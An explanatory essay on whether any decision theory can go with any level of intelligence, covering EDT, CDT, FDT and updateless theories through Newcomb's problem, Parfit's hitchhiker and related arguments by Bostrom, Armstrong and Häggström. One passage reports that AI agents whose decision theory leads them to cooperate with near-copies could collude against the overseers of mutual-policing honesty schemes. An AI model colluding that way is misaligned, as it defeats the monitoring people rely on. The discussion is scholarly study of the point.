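# Whether any decision theory can be combined with any level of intelligence

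## The orthogonality thesis and the rival decision theories

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an option based on an agent's beliefs and preferences. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, is the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that a highly intelligent agent might want almost anything. Decision-theoretic orthogonality is the similar claim that an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could follow more or less any decision theory. The alternative is that high capability rules some decision theories out.

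The question matters because the rival theories recommend different choices in certain cases, and philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem, the best known of these cases, have not produced a consensus. Very capable agents might also continue to disagree if decision-theoretic orthogonality is true. If it is false, an observer could infer something about how such an agent would choose just by knowing how capable it is.

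### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He held that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. His deliberately strange examples include an artificial mind that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or only about calculating digits of pi.

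Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguished it from "rationality", which many philosophers use to mean something more demanding. He illustrated the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still predict and plan impeccably, and so count as highly intelligent.

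Bostrom attached several caveats to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated motivations. An agent may need some processing power to have a goal, because having a goal partly means that it shapes the agent's decisions. An intelligent mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid. Bostrom also noted that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that anyone could easily build a superintelligent agent with a goal of their choosing. Finally, he allowed that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. Such an agent could perform very well in almost every domain but choose badly in a narrow class of problems, which is roughly how each camp in the dispute over decision theory sees the others.

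### Expected utility and the meaning of "if"

The main rival theories agree that an agent should maximise expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent wants it, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that, whether she is going to pass or fail, studying would only mean less fun, so she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chance of passing. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, while failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Her chance of passing is 90 per cent if she studies and 20 per cent if she does not. Studying therefore has an expected utility of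 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

In general, with the sum running over the possible outcomes *o* of an act *a*:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The dispute is almost entirely about how to interpret the word "if". An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the word is ambiguous. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it doesn't cause it to. Likewise, an act can be evidence for an outcome it cannot cause, and theorists disagree about whether an agent should count such evidence when weighing the act.

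Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it counts. "If" stands for ordinary conditional probability: the agent adds the supposition that she performs the act to everything else she believes, and works out what she would then expect. Writing *A* for her act, *O* for her observations, *U* for utility and E for the expectation by her own lights, she chooses the act *a* that maximises

E[U | A = a, O = x]

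Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the effects of the act count. The agent chooses the *a* that maximises

E[U | do(A = a), O = x]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets *A* to *a* in her model, removes the arrows that lead into *A*, and recalculates the probabilities of the effects of *A*, leaving all others unchanged. Some other formulations of causal decision theory don't use diagrams. In David Lewis's 1981 version, the agent lists the hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does, and weights each by a probability that stays the same whichever act she is considering. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats the main formulations as equivalent when their background assumptions hold.

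Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function, one that other people or machines may also be computing. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. In the same way, an agent's decision procedure will give the same answer wherever someone runs it or models it accurately. The FDT agent intervenes on that answer instead of on her bodily movement, and chooses the *a* that maximises

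E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

*P* stands for the agent's probabilities, and *G* for a diagram of what depends on what, which now includes logical as well as causal dependence. EDT uses the probability of an outcome given the act, CDT uses its probability under an intervention on the act, and FDT uses its probability under an intervention on the output of the decision procedure.

FDT is harder to apply than CDT or EDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares what an agent must know to apply each theory. An agent using EDT can record how similar agents fare in the same situation, and one using CDT can in principle run a randomised trial. An agent using FDT needs to know what would change if all instances of her decision procedure gave a different answer, and nobody can yet say, even in principle, how she would find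 that out. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. FDT still gives definite answers in the standard thought experiments, because their descriptions specify what depends on the agent's procedure.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

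| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money. An EDT agent treats her act as evidence about the prediction:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, whereas a CDT agent takes both. The CDT agent starts from some probability *p* that the opaque box is full, and she uses the same *p* for both acts because nothing she does now can change what is in the box. Taking only the opaque box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to her. Taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is exactly $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*.

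An FDT agent calculates the same two figures as the EDT agent, $990,000 and $11,000, and also takes one box, but for a different reason. In her model, the predictor's forecast depends on what her decision procedure outputs, because the predictor modelled that procedure. So when she imagines the procedure giving a different answer, she imagines a different forecast too.

Schwarz illustrates the intuitive case for two-boxing with a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the agent can follow that advice without hearing it. The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand, though it is disputed whether such a record can rank decision theories.

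The conflict arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these sums, an EDT agent prefers one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Neal therefore describes versions that could actually happen, in which a predictor with ordinary information about people exploits statistical patterns in their choices. He argues that two-boxing is rational in those versions. He also argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, where anything that reproduces a person's thinking reproduces their experience, someone in the middle of deciding could not then tell whether she was the person or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the million to go into the box, and CDT itself favours taking one box. Philosophers may resist the premises, but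 the argument illustrates that the same decision theory can recommend different acts when the agent's beliefs about the predictor differ, so an observer cannot tell which theory an agent follows just by seeing it take one box.

EDT and FDT recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem, which supposes, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. On the standard reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion is not a model of anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent has no reason to suppose that it would be absent if she decided differently. In the "tickle defence", defenders of EDT reply that the agent can already feel whether she craves a cigarette, and that once she has taken the craving into account, smoking gives her no further evidence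 of the lesion.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, the players also reason in exactly the same way and know it. Yudkowsky and Soares give each player $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

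A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and she gets $1,000 when the twin does the same. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too. An FDT agent cooperates because a single procedure produces both choices and she is deciding what it will output. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of the box.

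The theories can disagree even when the players are not exact duplicates. Schwarz considers a player who is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does. The prison terms are five years each if both confess, one year each if both stay silent, and eight years for a silent player whose partner confesses and goes free. By EDT's formula, her expected prison term is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if she confesses, so an EDT agent stays silent. A CDT agent still confesses. An FDT agent has grounds to stay silent if the players are working through the same reasoning, but not if the resemblance between them is merely statistical.

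### Parfit's hitchhiker and updatelessness

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a driver whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The driver promises a passing stranger a large reward for a ride home, but he can pay it only once he arrives. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. He cannot lie convincingly, so the stranger can tell, and the driver spends the night in the desert.

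Later writers raised the stakes and recast the story as a problem in decision theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying, dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, the fare is $1,000, and the driver who stops can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, she must decide whether to pay. A CDT agent would refuse because paying can no longer affect whether she gets a lift. An EDT agent would also refuse, because she already knows that she is in the city and would learn nothing new about her survival by paying. Both can foresee their refusal in the desert, so the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent would pay and can foresee that too, so the driver usually takes her to the city and she survives.

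EDT and CDT agents fail together in this case because both update. To update is to revise one's probabilities in the light of an observation and to judge one's options by the revised figures. After "I am in the city" has gone into the calculation, every possibility in which the traveller dies has dropped out of it, and $1,000 is simply a loss. An updateless agent does not judge her options in this way. She asks which policy, meaning a full plan of what to do on each possible observation, looked best before the observation came in, and then follows it. Measured from the desert, with free arrival in the city as zero and the driver equally reliable about either kind of traveller, the policies compare as follows:

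- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The updateless agent settles on paying and does not reopen the matter when she sees the cash machine.

Wei Dai gave this idea its first full statement in 2009, in the online essay *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and the result came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asked the reader to take the position of a program choosing its own output, with the physical universe as a larger program that runs it somewhere inside. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact version. For every mapping *f* from possible inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

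EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where *E* ranges over the ways the world's history might run and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight the agent gives to *E* on the supposition that she implements *f*. It finds the mapping with the highest score and from then on returns whatever output that mapping assigns to the input it receives. The input plays no part in the scoring.

Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. An agent who starts with $100 finishes with an average of $5,050 under a policy of paying, and with $100 under a policy of refusing. If the coin lands heads, the updateless agent pays, even though it will get nothing back. CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, although the reference entry *Updateless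 Decision Theory* notes that they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

Many philosophers count this against updatelessness. The same issue arises in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if she expects that the agent, seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. An FDT agent who sees both boxes full leaves the $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, Schwarz argues that the rational choice is to take both boxes, since this guarantees $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the case is equivalent to the hitchhiker's, where many people feel one ought to pay.

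MacDermott and colleagues separate two questions that the original presentation of FDT does not distinguish: whether an agent updates, and which kind of dependence she considers. Combining the possible answers produces six theories.

| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
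| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The row for updateless CDT describes an agent who considers only physical causes but chooses whole policies. She takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem but still defects against her twin, because her policy has no causal influence on the twin's. Dai's UDT belongs in the lower half of the table. MacDermott and colleagues place it close to FDT, though they note that neither theory has a full formal definition.

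The theories don't divide as neatly as the table suggests. According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online explainer, an agent who follows timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, pays the driver even without the updateless feature. She reasons that if her procedure had answered "refuse", she would have died in the desert. In the scheme of MacDermott and colleagues, however, an updating version of FDT does the opposite in the equivalent case with transparent boxes. The difference seems to depend on whether the agent, when she imagines a different output, may also imagine not having seen what she saw.

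### Where the theories agree

In most of life none of this makes any difference. Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition exactly. If everything that correlates with an agent's act does so because the act causes it, apart from the output of the decision procedure that produced the act, then

E[U | a] = E[U | do(a)] = E[U | do(FDT(P, G) = a)]

and all three rules select the same option. The student who wonders whether to study gets one answer from all of them. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, observes that the cases dividing EDT from CDT are "exotic" ones and typically involve a highly accurate predictor of the agent's acts. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that for this reason intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle which of the two is correct.

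An agent might become superb at chess, engineering or finance under any of these decision theories, as long as nobody is predicting or copying it, so success at such tasks wouldn't show which theory it follows. If high capability excludes some theories, and so limits orthogonality, the reason has to come from situations where the theories recommend different choices. Those situations involve predictors and copies, or an agent that can rewrite its own decision rule and must decide whether to keep it.

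People rarely face such situations in a pure form. MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems may face them often, because others can copy or inspect a system's code and weights. They give the example of several proposals for keeping AI systems honest, which have multiple agents police one another in the hope that the agents will settle into mutual defection. Agents whose decision theory leads them to cooperate with their near-copies could collude against their overseers instead.

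Decision theories also differ in their attitude to risk, which has nothing to do with predictors. An expected-utility maximiser ranks options by their average utility, so the spread of outcomes affects its choice only through the utilities themselves. Many people choose differently. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* treats the Allais paradox as a difficulty for the standard account separate from Newcomb's problem. In the paradox, people facing a pair of choices between lotteries favour certainty in a way that no assignment of utilities to the prizes can reproduce. A theory that permits such choices is a rival to all of those above.

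Another difference concerns gaps in preference. The theorems that justify representing an agent by a single utility function require her preferences to meet certain constraints, such as transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C). The usual versions also require her to rank every pair of options, if only as equally good. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may have no such ranking. She prefers neither, yet a slightly higher salary in law would not make her prefer law, as it would if she found the two careers equally good. A decision theory for her has to specify what she may choose in such cases, and the formulas for EDT, CDT and FDT do not.

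## Carrying the thesis over from goals to decision theories

The idea that any decision theory can go with any level of intelligence combines several claims, and some may be true while others are false. One is that for more or less any decision theory, there could be a highly capable agent that follows it. Another is that such an agent would keep following its theory even if it could rewrite itself. A third is that the agent would achieve its goals about as well as an equally capable agent with a different theory.

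A CDT agent that is superb at science and engineering seems possible. But if it expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week, it may see an advantage in becoming an agent that takes one box, and so stop being a CDT agent. If it cannot change itself, it will take both boxes and probably leave with $1,000. The agent can exist in both cases, but it doesn't keep its decision theory in the first and arguably doesn't succeed in the second.

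A filter is an argument against any of these claims, since it removes some theories from the range open to highly capable agents. Evidence that a theory's followers end up poorer is relevant to success, and evidence that they would rewrite themselves is relevant to retention. Neither kind of evidence shows that a capable follower of the theory could not exist.

Discussions of goals have a similar ambiguity. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an online essay, distinguishes the claim that intelligent agents with strange goals are possible from the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. For decision theories, the stronger claim would be that knowing how capable an agent is doesn't help predict which theory it follows. Showing that certain agents are possible cannot establish this, because it depends on which agents people actually build. Tests of language models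 are more relevant.

### Weak and strong orthogonality

The answer may also depend on an agent's environment. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a weak version of Bostrom's thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, for more or less any pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. On the strong version, more or less any pairing is compatible in every environment.

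Their counterexamples count only against the strong version. In one, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, rewarding her would bring the AGI no benefit. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to treat it well. The AGI would do better if it visibly changed its utility function so that it disliked breaking its word. It would then have a new final goal, which it adopted because it was intelligent enough to see the advantage.

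How far such changes go depends on the other agents in the AGI's environment. If the AGI is by far the most powerful, it can keep its goal regardless of how others treat it. If it faces a few powerful agents, it will probably make some changes. If it is one of many equals and doing slightly worse than the others is fatal, Miller and colleagues expect it to replace almost all of its original utility function with one suited to survival.

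The same distinction applies to decision theories. The weak claim is that for more or less any decision theory and any level of intelligence, some environment suits an agent that combines them. A world in which nothing correlates with an agent's acts except through their effects would suit EDT, CDT and FDT equally. The strong claim also covers worlds full of predictors and copies, and is much more doubtful. Power protects an agent less from an ill-suited decision theory than from ill-suited goals. An AGI without rivals might still run many copies of itself, and if each copy cared only about its own payoff, the copies could face the twin prisoner's dilemma.

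Alice's case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. If Alice could read the AGI's decision procedure, an FDT agent could keep its original utility function and still pay her. An agent can therefore solve the problem by changing either its utility function or its decision theory. Miller and colleagues deliberately leave open which decision theory a fully rational agent would adopt.

### Armstrong's existence argument

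Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He makes no claim about how goals and intelligence would change together over time.

His argument begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable way its surroundings might work, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it would pursue any reward signal it was given. So at this level of abstraction, a supremely effective agent exists for any goal that a reward signal can track.

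Armstrong then moves to agents that could exist physically. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with some goal G, designing a second agent that could exist in our universe and would pursue G as effectively as possible. If the designer succeeds, the second agent is a physically possible, highly intelligent agent with goal G. It does not matter that the designer is impossible, because the thought experiment only has to identify a design.

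Anyone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goal G, no design for an efficient agent with that goal exists. It follows that a highly motivated human society with vast resources and a million years to work would fail to build one, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong calls these extraordinarily strong claims. The denial is somewhat weaker than they suggest, since it needs only one such goal among a vast number. But a critic still has to name the goal and explain why every attempt would fail.

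*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a shorter argument from Yudkowsky. If it is possible to work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, one can build a paperclip-seeking agent by connecting the answer to its motor output. The counterpart for decision theories is to connect one very good model of the world to different choice rules.

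Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, provide formulas that show how this could work. Their model contains an act *a*, an outcome *e* and a hidden state *s*, which covers facts that the agent cannot observe when it chooses. The hidden state can influence both the act and the outcome. A single probability distribution describes all three:

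P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

Each theory uses this distribution to work out how likely an outcome is, summing over the hidden states:

- EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)
- CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full, and Everitt and colleagues set the chance of that at 50 per cent. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the EDT agent uses a 99 per cent chance that the box is full when it evaluates taking one box, and a 1 per cent chance when it evaluates taking both. It therefore values one box at $990,000 and both boxes at $11,000. The CDT agent uses 50 per cent for both acts, so it values one box at $500,000 and both boxes at $501,000. The two agents have the same information about the boxes, the predictor and themselves. A designer could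 turn one into the other by replacing that factor, without making it any worse at predicting the world.

This makes the existence claim very plausible for EDT and CDT, but it is harder to apply to FDT, which still lacks a general account of what depends on an agent's decision procedure. Everitt and colleagues point out that their causal diagrams omit the logical link between an agent and an opponent running the same source code. An engineer needs a precise question before connecting the answer to motor output, so for now the construction works for FDT only in problems whose descriptions include such links.

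Armstrong's step from an ideal designer to a physical agent also needs adjusting. A designer with goal G generally wants its successor to have goal G, but a designer that follows CDT doesn't necessarily want its successor to follow CDT. It will build whichever agent it expects to serve its goal best, and in a world with predictors, that agent might be one that takes one box.

The remedy is to make the decision theory part of the assignment. Armstrong allows for designers who do not care about G themselves but have been promised a reward by a powerful being if they build an agent with that goal, and destruction if they fail. The same being could demand an agent that is a brilliant engineer and follows CDT. It is hard to see why a society with a million years to work on this would have to fail.

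### Whether the choice rule is part of intelligence

A more serious difficulty is the meaning of "intelligence". Armstrong thinks "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term, and his test is whether an agent can "effectively achieve its goals in general situations". The reference entry *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise interprets Bostrom as defining intelligence as instrumental rationality. On this definition, a goal is separate from intelligence because it determines only what the agent is trying to achieve. But a decision theory determines how the agent chooses means, and intelligence in this sense is the ability to choose effective ones. Similarly, a chess player of any skill level could have any reason for wanting to win, but could not use just any method of choosing moves.

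Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, suggests that all intelligence may be instrumental. He was replying to Müller and Cannon, who argued that people who make the standard case for existential risk from AI confuse the ability to serve a given goal with a more general intelligence that includes ethical reasoning. If Häggström is right, it is hard to find a non-instrumental part of intelligence that could vary independently of the choice rule.

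He also observes that rationality seems useful for almost any goal, so working out which decision theory is rational may be crucial to understanding how a superintelligent AI would reason. This suggests that capable agents would tend towards the correct theory, if there is one, whatever their goals.

In one of Häggström's examples, an agent's decision theory affects whether it keeps its goal. A stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. Häggström holds that a CDT or EDT agent would comply, because that leads to more paperclips. The argument seems to fail for an FDT agent, since FDT is partly motivated by the aim of protecting agents from this kind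 of blackmail.

A defender of decision-theoretic orthogonality can respond by defining intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to model the world and predict what will happen. The EDT and CDT agents in the Newcomb calculation are then equally intelligent, since they have the same model. The definition quoted from Bostrom in the previous section also includes planning and means-ends reasoning, which are harder to separate from a decision theory. To plan, an agent must work out what would happen if it took each available action, and the theories disagree about how to interpret that "if". Skill at planning is therefore independent of the choice of theory only for problems where the disagreement makes no difference.

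Defining intelligence as instrumental rationality is not enough to refute orthogonality either. The definition may imply that some choice rules are incompatible with the highest intelligence, but not which ones. A defender of CDT thinks that once the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both is the effective way to pursue money. To exclude CDT on these grounds, a critic needs a standard of effectiveness that does not simply assume CDT is wrong.

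*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection, to separating knowledge from values in general. Classical decision theory represents an agent's knowledge and utilities as independent variables, but what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Such an agent might have no neutral model of the world that an engineer could detach and connect to a new choice rule. This would be a reason to doubt that evolution, and perhaps training, would produce every combination of intelligence and decision theory, but it would not rule out designing any of them on purpose.

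### Formal measures of intelligence

One might hope that a formal measure of intelligence would settle whether the choice rule is part of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in 2007. Häggström quotes their informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In mathematical form, the score of an agent with policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

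The sum runs over computable environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more.

In this set-up, the environment receives the agent's acts and returns observations and rewards. It has no other information about the agent. Everitt and colleagues call such models "dualistic", and note that they are accurate for a program playing chess or Go. Each act then has a fixed probability of leading to each outcome, whether the agent treats the act as evidence or as an intervention. EDT and CDT therefore recommend the same acts in every problem the measure contains, and receive the same score.

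Everitt and colleagues instead use a "physicalistic" model, in which the agent is part of its environment and the hidden state can contain information about the agent. EDT and CDT can disagree when P(*s* | *a*) differs from P(*s*) for some state that the act does not cause. Everitt and colleagues argue that such situations are fairly common. For example, employers predict whether employees will be trustworthy, and parents predict what their children intend to do.

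Everitt and colleagues also extend the theories to agents that make a series of choices, and find that EDT has two natural versions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its plans for later acts as evidence. CDT has only one version because a CDT agent treats neither its current act nor its planned later acts as evidence. They programmed all three agents and ran them on five problems.

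| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | decline, one box | decline, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Kitten with a doctor | see doctor, don't pet | skip doctor, don't pet | see doctor, pet |

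The contract costs $300,000 and commits the agent to paying $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction, because signing then causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. The evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, so they see no need to pay for the contract.

The kitten problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion. A parasite makes people fond of cats, so petting a kitten is evidence of infection but does not cause it. In the longer version, a doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because its plan not to pet any kitten is already evidence that it is healthy. The action-evidential agent does not count that plan as evidence, so it sees the doctor.

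A broader measure of intelligence could include problems like these, but its ranking would then depend on which ones its designers chose and how they weighted them. Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by the utility they yield, and by that standard CDT does worse in the Newcomb problems and EDT does worse in the kitten problems.

Another difficulty is that the probabilities of acts and observations are not enough to determine what CDT recommends. Everitt and colleagues start from a model with several hidden states and construct another with only one, which gives the same probabilities for every sequence of acts and observations. The evidential agents behave the same way in both models, but the CDT agent behaves differently wherever it disagreed with the action-evidential agent in the original. Someone must therefore also decide which uncertainties belong in the hidden state, and Everitt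 and colleagues regard the general principle for doing so as an open question.

### Turning a decision theory into a goal

There is a much quicker argument for decision-theoretic orthogonality. *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, notes that one can often represent following a moral rule as maximising a utility function that equals 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. In this sense, any agent that makes a finite number of decisions maximises some utility function. One could treat "choose as CDT recommends" as a goal in the same way. If any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so can this one, and decision-theoretic orthogonality seems to follow.

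But treating a decision theory as a goal makes the thesis trivial. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent both want money but disagree about how to get it in Newcomb's problem. If following CDT becomes the CDT agent's goal, the agent no longer wants money. It wants to do what CDT would recommend to someone who wanted money, and it achieves this by taking both boxes, whatever they contain. Since its utility now depends only on its own act, EDT and FDT would also recommend taking both boxes, and ending up poor would not count as failure.

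The new agent would also respond differently to a chance to rewrite itself. An agent that uses CDT to get money may abandon it for a rule that it expects to earn more, whereas an agent whose final goal is to conform to CDT has a reason to keep it, because changing the rule would make its later choices conform less. Turning the theory into a goal therefore makes it much easier to show that the agent could exist, keep CDT and succeed, but leaves open whether a capable agent could use CDT to pursue something else.

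A substantive version of the thesis must therefore hold the goal fixed and vary only the decision theory. An observer may find it hard to tell which has changed. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AGI gives itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail. It may then behave much like an FDT agent that has kept its original goal.

### Values, beliefs and priors

Even if capable agents with almost any decision theory could exist, greater intelligence might push them towards the same one. People who expect this tend to see decision theories as similar to beliefs. Intelligent agents who disagree about the age of a rock should come to agree as they gather evidence, whereas agents with different final goals may never agree on what to pursue, however much they learn.

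In an online discussion, one commenter argued that decision theories are more like values in this respect, and saw no reason to expect sufficiently intelligent agents to converge. The commenter thought CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves to follow different rules. Another commenter expected considerable convergence and compared decision theories to Bayesian priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence.

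Priors illustrate how convergence can be real but limited. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E* is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Two agents who begin with different probabilities for *H* often move closer together as they see the same evidence. But an agent who begins with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever she observes. So agents with suitably similar priors can converge with each other without converging with everyone else. The second commenter guessed that decision theories form classes like this, and that all actual minds might fall into a single class, but was not confident because the question had received so little study.

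One problem with the analogy is that it is unclear what would play the role of evidence. A CDT agent and an EDT agent could watch a thousand people face Newcomb's problem and agree about how much each person won, but still disagree about what to do. Further observation would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the facts.

An agent's assessment of its own decision rule could lead it to change that rule. Häggström explains why an intelligent agent would usually keep its final goal. A paperclip maximiser considering a different goal asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and its current goal nearly always wins. A CDT agent, however, may find that adopting a different decision rule would cause better results. In this respect, decision theories are more open to revision than goals. But each agent still uses its current rule to judge the alternatives, so agents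 that start with different rules may not converge on the same one.

The same applies to behaviour that looks like convergence. The second commenter thought it obvious that more intelligent agents would learn to cooperate with their copies. The reply was that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate only with copies whose choices depended causally on the rewrite. Such an agent and an FDT agent might cooperate in many of the same cases while following different theories.

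### The argument from philosophical ability

Wei Dai suggested another route to convergence in 2012, in response to Armstrong's draft. Perhaps an agent cannot improve itself beyond a certain point without philosophical ability, meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalise. If the same ability led every agent to adopt a particular goal, orthogonality between intelligence and goals would fail above that point. Dai argued only that people understood philosophy too poorly to dismiss this possibility as very unlikely.

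Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should lead to any particular goal. He said the same claim about mathematical ability would not seem plausible. Dai replied that choosing a decision theory and choosing a final goal both involve asking what one ought to do. Humans seem able to revise both through philosophical reflection, whereas animals and the narrow AI systems of the time could revise neither. A single underlying ability would explain why these two abilities occur together. Dai thought a major part of it might be a dislike of arbitrariness, which could lead an agent to reject arbitrary goals.

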